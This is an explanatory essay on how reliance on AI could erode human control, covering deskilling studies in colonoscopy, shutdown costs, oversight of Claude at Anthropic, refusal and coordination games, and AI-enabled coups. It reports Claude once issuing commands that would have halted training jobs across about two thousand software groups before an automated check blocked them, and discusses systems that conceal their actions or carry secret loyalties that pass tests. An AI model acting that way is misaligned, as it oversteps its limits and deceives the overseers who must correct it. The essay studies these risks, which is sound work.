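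People who had sent messages written by Claude often noticed the problem quickly, saying things like "it wasn't me", but most who had adopted a false belief kept believing it. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, so user satisfaction is a poor way to detect the problem. A company that trained its models to win approval could make the problem worse while increasing customer satisfaction.

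In conversations on which users had sent feedback, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why. The models had changed, but the kind of people who send feedback, or how much they trusted AI, may have changed too.

The low overall rates are evidence against the claim that most people are surrendering their judgement to chatbots, but they are little evidence about institutions. A citizen could ignore every chatbot and still have no influence over an automated tax office. *Who's in Charge?* suggests one way the two problems could be connected, though nobody has yet tested it. Before AI systems replace people outright, people who work with AI may outcompete people who work without it. If these human-AI teams produce work that doesn't reflect their human members' values, competition would spread that work anyway.

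### Skills that people stop using

The same researchers don't count every lost skill as disempowerment. Few people can navigate by the stars now that they have satellite navigation, and most are no worse off. But the US Naval Academy, which had dropped celestial navigation by 2006, started teaching it again in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack the satellite signals. Losing a skill can be harmless as long as the machine works and nobody needs to switch it off.

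The best-known evidence that AI erodes professional skill comes from colonoscopy. A doctor guides a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyse the video and mark suspicious spots. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without the software in the three months before and after its introduction. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before the change (226 of 795) and 22.4% after it (145 of 648).

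A fall of that size matters to patients, but the study cannot show that AI caused it. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use the software, and they followed the doctors for only a few months in one country. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the season may have affected the results.

The review found no other direct study of the question, but Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in Norway and did not find it (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Their 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres, a convenient substitute for the adenoma rate.

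| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly worse without it afterwards than before they had used it.

The Norwegian trial is larger, and it followed the same doctors through all three phases. But it also leaves room for a substantial loss. Its 95% confidence interval for the experienced doctors runs from an odds ratio of 0.76 to one of 1.12, where 1 means no change. Starting from 28.3%, the lower figure would mean a detection rate of

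$$\frac{0.76 \times \frac{0.283}{0.717}}{1 + 0.76 \times \frac{0.283}{0.717}} \approx 23\%,$$

which would be nearly as large a fall as the one in Poland. Among the inexperienced doctors, the extra practice they gained during the trial could have hidden some loss of skill, and several performed few procedures in the last phase.

AI may even help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who had learned with the software did better in later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally, though the study included only six doctors.

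These studies leave it uncertain whether a few months with AI makes an experienced doctor worse, and they can't show what would happen over twenty years. An institution could lose a skill even if none of its staff did, as with the law firm that stopped training juniors. Spotting polyps is a narrow skill that doctors can practise several times a day. An official who drafts tax rules might do so only a few times a year, and would have far fewer chances to relearn the work.

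### The price of switching off

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed operations and some television channels went off the air. AI did not cause the failure. The update made a program look for a 21st piece of data where there were only 20, and CrowdStrike's tests missed the error.

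CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but recovery took days because staff had to repair many machines by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while other large American airlines recovered sooner. The disruption from losing the same software depended heavily on what else an organisation had to fall back on.

Shutting down a dangerous AI system could be harder than recovering from the CrowdStrike outage. CrowdStrike's customers knew what had gone wrong and could soon use their computers again, whereas a government that no longer trusted an AI system might have nothing to replace it with. Unlike those customers, the government could plan the shutdown and switch the system off in one office at a time, provided the system did not resist.

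The decision to switch off depends on how sure people are that something is wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that the system is causing a disaster, $H$ the harm that a shutdown would prevent and $S$ the cost of the shutdown. Switching off is worthwhile if

$$pH > S, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p > \frac{S}{H}.$$

Suppose that $H$ is 100. For a hospital whose staff could return to paper records within a day, shutting the system down might mean a loss of 2, so the hospital should do it if the chance that the system is causing a disaster seems even slightly above 2%. Ten years later, when no remaining staff remember the old procedures, the loss might be 40. The managers would then be right to leave the system running even if they thought there was a one-in-three chance that it was causing a disaster. These invented numbers illustrate how dependence can weaken control long before a shutdown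 becomes impossible, because people need more evidence to justify one, and a system that conceals its actions would try to keep that evidence from them.

A more powerful system could also do more harm, which raises $H$ and makes it reasonable to act on a weaker suspicion. If the harm could include permanent loss of control, even a very expensive shutdown might be justified. But the managers who ordered it would have to justify the expense immediately, and even if they were right, there might never be any evidence that they had prevented a disaster.

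Shared systems make the problem worse. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures may spread more widely if essential institutions rely on the same models or infrastructure. Shared systems are also harder to shut down. In the example of the hundred offices, one office could switch off its AI and borrow staff from its neighbours, but if all hundred had to do so in the same week, they would compete for the same few retired officials.

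Organisations do sometimes take back work they have given to AI. In 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. The following year it started recruiting people again, because its chief executive thought the quality of service had suffered. Klarna noticed the problem and could afford to correct it, which is good evidence that automation can be reversed. Rehiring was also easy, since many people still knew how to answer customers' questions and other companies still employed them.

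### How Anthropic supervises Claude

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the code the company added to its projects. That share passed 90% in September. Research has changed even faster. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based this estimate on ratings by its own models.

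The share of code is a weak measure of who is in control. Programmers once wrote the instructions that computers run directly. Programs called compilers now produce nearly all of them, but this hasn't put compilers in control of software companies. Unlike a compiler, which translates what a programmer has written, Claude decides how to do the job. If it leads a research project, it may also decide which results to follow up. The rise from 1% to 26% is therefore more significant than the 90%.

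People supervised the work that Claude led but did not approve every action, because Anthropic's staff also use automatic checking by default. In one long session, Claude tried to stop programs across about two thousand groups of running software, which would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The automated check caught the commands before they ran. At Anthropic, AI does much of the routine supervision, while people decide what to work on and review the results. Human testers caught few dangerous commands, so this may well be safer than asking engineers to approve everything. But it makes people's control depend on a second AI system, which might share the first one's faults.

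METR spent about eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that AI mainly helped human researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". People still seem to be doing the most important work, which gives them a practical way to intervene. If AI learns to do that work too, people's control will depend much more on how well they can review what it does.

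Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Anthropic's reason is understandable, and publishing methods for speeding up AI research could be dangerous. But the public can hardly give informed consent to AI building its own successors if it cannot see the most important evidence of how far this has gone.

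### Staying able to take over again

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that designers can choose how much an AI system does without asking, however capable it is. It distinguishes five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The evidence from Claude Code suggests that approver is a weak role, at least for a long series of small actions. A collaborator, who shares the planning and does some of the work, has more reason to pay attention and more chance to stay in practice.

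People learn to judge difficult work mainly by doing similar work themselves, and an official who only compares options drafted by AI gets no practice at drafting them. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let their pilots fly by hand more often, because it was concerned that constant autopilot use could erode their skills. A tax office could likewise have its staff draft some rules without AI each year.

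Practising without AI can lead to worse results. In the Norwegian trial, the inexperienced doctors found a polyp in 39.5% of patients with the software and 31.9% without it. If they regularly put it aside to stay in practice, they would miss polyps in some patients that the software would have caught. The software made no significant difference for the experienced doctors, so they could practise without it with little harm to patients. Practising without AI will worsen results most in jobs where AI is much better than people, which are also the jobs where people will find it hardest to keep up.

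Institutions also need to rehearse working without AI, much as hospitals test their emergency generators. A ministry that switches off its AI systems for a day will find out which passwords its staff don't know, which data they can't read and which tasks they can't do. A day is probably too short to reveal every problem, because staff can postpone difficult work until the systems are back on. A month-long rehearsal would reveal more but would be far more expensive.

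After a deliberate handover, people might be unable to hold such rehearsals without the AI's permission. Some supporters of an emergency handover hope that the systems would later give power back, which would require people who could use it. Practice would seem most wasteful when those people most needed it, because the AI would be doing the job well.

Companies could give outsiders more ability to intervene. Anthropic plans to place independent evaluators from several organisations inside the company to verify its safety practices and report incidents. It has also said that the world should have the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Inspectors would make it more likely that somebody noticed a problem, but they would not make a shutdown any easier for the companies and governments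 that had come to depend on the system.

### Measuring control instead of convenience

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general problem as a gap between what AI systems can do, $C_{\text{AI}}$, and people's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them, $C_{\text{control}}$:

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t).$$

They stress that neither quantity has an agreed unit and that a growing gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate. People control many machines that are far stronger than they are. Researchers need narrower measurements to find out whether people are losing control of AI.

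Most figures companies publish measure how much people use AI. A rise in use could mean that people have given up control or only that they have found a better tool, and other figures would help distinguish the two.

| Setting | Could reflect convenience | Would indicate a loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Programming with an agent | More actions go ahead without approval | Users catch fewer of the dangerous commands that testers plant |
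| Medicine | More doctors use detection software | Doctors find fewer growths without it than they did before they had it |
| AI research | AI writes more of the code | Researchers find fewer deliberately planted flaws, or cannot continue a project without AI |
| Government | Officials accept more recommendations | A rehearsal without AI takes longer or fails |

Planting errors to test workers is already routine in some jobs. Airport scanners sometimes insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a harmless bag to check that the screener is paying attention. A tax office could also plant a few false recommendations a month, as long as somebody removed them before they affected a taxpayer. The tests would have to include subtle errors as well as obvious ones, since a misaligned system's mistakes would not necessarily be easy to find.

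As with the self-torturer's settings, people have to compare the present with the starting point to notice a decline. Nobody could have noticed a fall in the Polish doctors' detection rate without the three months of records from before the software was introduced.

How quickly people can recover a skill matters as much as how far it has declined. The Polish doctors' loss of skill would be a nuisance if two weeks of practice restored their old detection rate, but much more serious if the hospital no longer employed anyone who could teach them.

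## Whether refusal by some people is enough

A hospital that can still work from paper records can refuse an AI system it distrusts. Refusing protects its own patients, but the developer can sell the system to every other hospital in the country. Refusal achieves much more when the refuser withholds something nobody else can supply.

Suppose a plan involves ten people, each of whom would refuse with probability $r$, whatever the others did. If the plan needs all ten, the chance that at least one of them stops it is

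$$1-(1-r)^{10}.$$

If a plan needs only one of the ten people, they stop it only if all ten refuse, which has a probability of $r^{10}$, where $r$ is each person's chance of refusing. With $r$ at 20%, they would stop a plan that needs all ten 89% of the time, but a plan that needs only one about once in ten million times. Even if $r$ were 90%, at least one person would agree to help with the plan that needs only one 65% of the time.

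### Whose agreement matters

Five groups could refuse to help AI gain power, and each has something different to withhold.

| Group | What its members can refuse | What limits the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | To train, release or connect a system | A competitor may do it instead |
| Governments | To allow a model's release, export or military use | Other governments may allow it |
| Armed forces | To put AI in charge of weapons, or to obey an unlawful order | Machines may replace the people who refuse |
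| Users | To buy a service or follow its advice | Each user is a tiny part of the market |
| The public | To vote for politicians or building projects that favour AI | Elections are rare, and companies can build elsewhere |

The people most able to refuse often lack the right to decide for everyone else. A developer can cancel a training run immediately, but nobody elected it to accept or reject a risk on the public's behalf. The public has a better claim to decide but can act only indirectly. Elected governments come closest to having both the right and the means, because they can bind every company in their territory.

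The US government did something like this in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Anthropic's models were available again on 1 July, less than three weeks later. So a government can stop a release quickly. But voters can't judge whether officials are refusing the right things without knowing how they decide, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models.

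### Two firms and human review

Two AI companies, A and B, each have to decide whether to keep paying people to review what their systems do. Review slows a company down, so a company that drops it takes customers from one that doesn't. If both drop it, neither gains customers and both have more accidents. The table shows invented results, with company A's listed first.

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
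|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops review** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps review, A gets 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If B drops review, A gets 2 by dropping it and 1 by keeping it. A therefore does better by dropping review whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both drop review and get 2, although both would have got 3 by keeping it.

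Now suppose a regulator imposes a penalty $f$ on any firm that drops review. Dropping review then brings a firm $4-f$ instead of 3 if the other firm keeps it, and $2-f$ instead of 1 if the other firm drops it too. Keeping review is better in both cases if $f > 1$. With a penalty of 1.5, both firms keep review, both get 3, and neither pays the penalty. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a law requiring review even if it would drop review without one.

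The penalty has to be larger if firms can hide what they do. If inspectors catch a violation with probability $q$, a firm's expected penalty is $qf$, so the regulator needs $qf > 1$. If inspectors catch one violation in four, the penalty would have to be above 4, which is more than a firm can earn in any cell of the table.

The firms might manage without a regulator if they faced the same choice with every new model. Each could keep review until the other dropped it, and then drop it for good. Let $\delta$ be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. A firm that always keeps review can expect a total of $3/(1-\delta)$, while one that drops it gets 4 once and 2 in every later round. Keeping review is at least as good if

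$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 4 + \frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

This works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. It also fails if a firm expects its next model to settle the race, because the firm then has little reason to fear what its rival will do in later rounds.

AI companies describe their position in much the same way. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing agreement among them that AI may soon need to slow down, but that slowing down alone would put a company at too great a disadvantage. In June, Anthropic called for a global mechanism to slow or pause development. It said that all the leading companies would have to take part and would need a credible way to show they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving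 itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think the call was genuine. The two-firm example can't show whether it was, because a firm that wants a binding rule and a firm that only pretends to want one would both continue at full speed until somebody imposed it.

Dario Amodei thinks one company can improve the others' incentives by setting an example, which he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and those companies often then take an interest in it. In the two-firm example, a recruiting advantage worth more than 1 would have the same effect as the penalty. But Amodei admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds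 up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices.

A government can also penalize a firm that refuses. Anthropic would not let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that OpenAI and Google were said to be negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Nearly a thousand employees of the two companies signed a letter urging their employers to resist the pressure. Anthropic's refusal kept its own models out of these uses but couldn't stop the military from looking for another supplier.

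### Soldiers, officials and AI-enabled coups

In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Commanders later testified that they had been told to drag lawmakers out of the chamber and had not done it. The lawmakers voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

Anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed many other people to help, and some of them may refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could remove this protection. If AI systems could fight, spy, plan and run government offices, a handful of people could seize power without that help. The owner of a robot army would only have to instruct it, without the persuasion that David Hume thought a despot's guards required.

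Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. The head of a state or company could replace staff with AI systems that openly obey only that person. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty, so that they pass every test and work normally for the army until the person they secretly serve gives them orders. Or a small group could keep the best systems to itself and use them to plan, hack or design weapons far better than anyone else could.

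As a rough illustration, if a coup needs ten commanders and each has a 20% chance of refusing, there is an 89% chance that at least one will refuse and stop it. If AI replaces eight of them, the chance falls to 36%. Real commanders don't decide independently, since one who sees others refuse may find the courage to join them, but software could remove that effect too.

Developers could train AI systems to refuse illegal orders, and Davidson and colleagues recommend that systems not help with a coup, no matter who asks. This might work better than relying on soldiers, who can be frightened or bribed. However, copies of one model will probably all make the same decision, whereas soldiers each make their own. If somebody has tampered with that model, none of the copies may refuse. Armies could reduce this risk by buying systems from several developers and letting outsiders check them for secret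 loyalties.

A coup of this kind would leave a person in charge, so it wouldn't be an AI takeover, but it would disempower nearly everybody else. It could also lead to an AI takeover, because a ruler who has replaced the guards with AI no longer has people who could stop the AI if it were misaligned.

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, tentatively concludes that rule by AI would be less bad than rule by people who seized power, because today's models are more patient and honest than most people and someone who would seize a country is likely to be worse than average. But an AI system that seized power would also be unrepresentative, because the attempt would suggest that its training had failed. The comparison rests mostly on guesses about systems nobody has built. Whichever kind of takeover would be worse, a few people's consent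 to using AI to seize power would not protect everyone else.

### What the public thinks of handing over decisions

Survey results differ greatly depending on the decision people are asked about. In 2021 IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about reducing the number of members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support was 66% in Spain and 75% in China, while 69% of people in Britain and 60% in the United States were against. With about 250 people per country, the national figures could easily be off by six percentage points, but the gap between Spain and Britain is far too large for that to explain.

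The Pew Research Center asked 11,004 American adults in December 2022 whether they would favour or oppose employers using AI at different stages of hiring. 41% opposed using AI to review job applications and 28% favoured it, while 71% opposed using it to make the final decision and 7% favoured it. People seem to object much more to AI making the final decision than to AI reviewing applications, although the review already decides who has a chance.

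Few people in either survey had used a modern chatbot. In spring 2025, Gallup asked about 3,100 American adults whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. Eighty percent said it should, while 9% preferred that AI be developed as quickly as possible. Opinion doesn't seem to have become more favorable to AI since. Gregory Conti writes in *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here* (2026), an opinion piece, that recent polling shows Americans' attitudes ranging mostly "from ambivalence to horror".

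These answers are reasonable evidence that most Americans want limits on AI, but not much evidence of how many would refuse anything. Someone can tell a pollster that AI development should slow down and then ask a chatbot to write their job application. The surveys also included no questions about giving AI permanent authority. A better survey would have the same people judge two arrangements, one that voters could cancel and one that they couldn't.

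### The employees' letter on pacing

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they asked for preparations, not an immediate slowdown. That let people sign even if they thought a slowdown was premature.

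The signatories were not refusing to do anything and could go on building the systems that worried them. Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, counted them as about 4% of the staff of three large companies: 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind division. The companies could replace 4% of their staff fairly easily, but this group included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. If many of the most senior researchers stopped work together, their companies would probably have to slow down. These researchers will have less leverage as AI does more of the research.

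The letter did make the subject respectable. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and in September Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress. The essay proposes that companies admit independent evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic unilaterally committed to admitting evaluators. Amodei expects some agreements between companies to need government support because they are legally difficult.

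Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter understated the danger. He objected that a phrase such as "address emerging risks" could refer either to today's security problems or to machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is ambiguous but thinks it was the right choice, because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures. But the ambiguity means nobody can tell from a signature how much the signer would be willing to give up.

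### Anthropic's training delay

Four months after the letter, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted more time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment work. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

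The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive if Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks. The median estimate in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) is only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is this small largely because Anthropic would continue its research during the delay.

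The estimate is a poor measure of whether the delay was worthwhile. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model harder to steal, that helps even if no one else slows down. But the estimate shows how little one company can do about the general pace. Only Anthropic loses by waiting, while its rivals can carry on.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on improving later models. Lifland expects that doing this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law requiring waits of perhaps 60 to 90 days. By the same estimates, such a law would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, if it took effect in January 2027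 and covered every improvement to a model.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Waiting has a limited effect because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the same model of AI progress, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

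Critics disagree about how much credit Anthropic deserves. Lifland calls the 14-day wait non-negligible and good practice for longer waits. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei was proposing to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, but now thinks the proposal is closer to 85. He thinks the driver should stop.

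### Local votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, American voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B reported that opponents elsewhere complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

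These voters refused something AI needs, and they were entitled to, since the buildings would have stood in their own communities. Their votes restrict construction there but don't close existing data centres, and a company can look for another town or country. A developer that needs one site and has fifty candidates is in the same position as the plan that needs only one of ten people to agree.

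Refusals by enough towns could still slow AI development. If suitable land with a good power supply becomes scarce, every new data centre will cost more and take longer to build. Nobody would have to decide which models are dangerous, but harmless uses would be slowed too. A town that objected only to its electricity bills might also welcome a data centre with its own power station. The votes are therefore good evidence that people can organise against AI infrastructure, but they only weakly suggest that voters were refusing to hand over power to AI.

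### Human control of military AI

In 2024 the presidents of the United States and China, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. In its own account, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

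If both governments mean it, they have refused to let AI make military decisions alone. This matters more than one company's refusal because these two countries are the most able to build weapons that do so. But "involved" could mean that an officer studies the evidence for an hour or presses a button within three seconds. Anthropic's paid testers were also involved, yet they stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

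Neither country can easily check what the other does. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare this with a nuclear treaty that banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed another that looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable measurement exists for AI. A drone that waits for human approval may be physically identical to one that doesn't, and its owner could change the software after the inspectors left.

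Armed forces may also find it harder to refuse once they rely on AI. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) describes an April meeting that explored whether AI companies could hold talks with governments and weapons experts before that happens. There is much less room for restraint once nuclear planners have adopted a system. An oral promise is a modest beginning, but it is easier to make now than after both armies have reorganised around AI.

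### Few companies and fewer chip makers

There is good reason to be more hopeful than the two-firm example suggests, because only a few companies build the most capable models and their leaders can meet in one room, as they did in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary agreement with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI “constitution” crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering giving the agreement legal force. Until that happens, a company that breaks its promise faces no fixed penalty.

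Refusing to supply chips is a stronger form of refusal, because the most advanced ones depend on TSMC's factories and ASML's machines. A refusal by either company would affect nearly everyone. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, took part in the White House meeting. Governments can also use chips to enforce an agreement, because data centres are much easier to find than software. Amodei supports three American bills on chip controls, partly to answer the worry that China would overtake American companies that slowed down. But controls on new chips don't affect the ones companies already have. Chinese companies also release capable models that anyone can download, and nobody can withdraw a model once people have copies.

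The United States might not have to wait for an agreement with China before it acts. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's plan, AI 2040, puts international coordination first. If the United States starts alone, China could catch up during a long slowdown.

People who favour a slowdown disagree about how long it would have to last. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, in which case a handful of American companies and one government might be enough. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so China would have to agree too, and the Americans acting alone could only provide time for negotiations.

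Forecasters at the Swift Centre estimated a 19% chance that deliberate pacing of any kind would delay by a year or more the arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, according to Oscar in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*. This is a prediction of what people will do, and they could still decide to act differently.

Concentrating control of AI makes refusal easier, but it also lets a few people decide for everyone. A government that controlled who could use the best chips and models could stop a reckless company. It could also keep those models for itself, giving it the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. They recommend sharing access to powerful systems among several bodies that can check one another, such as courts, legislatures and independent auditors. That would make a coup harder, but each additional body with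 access could also misuse the systems or let somebody steal them.
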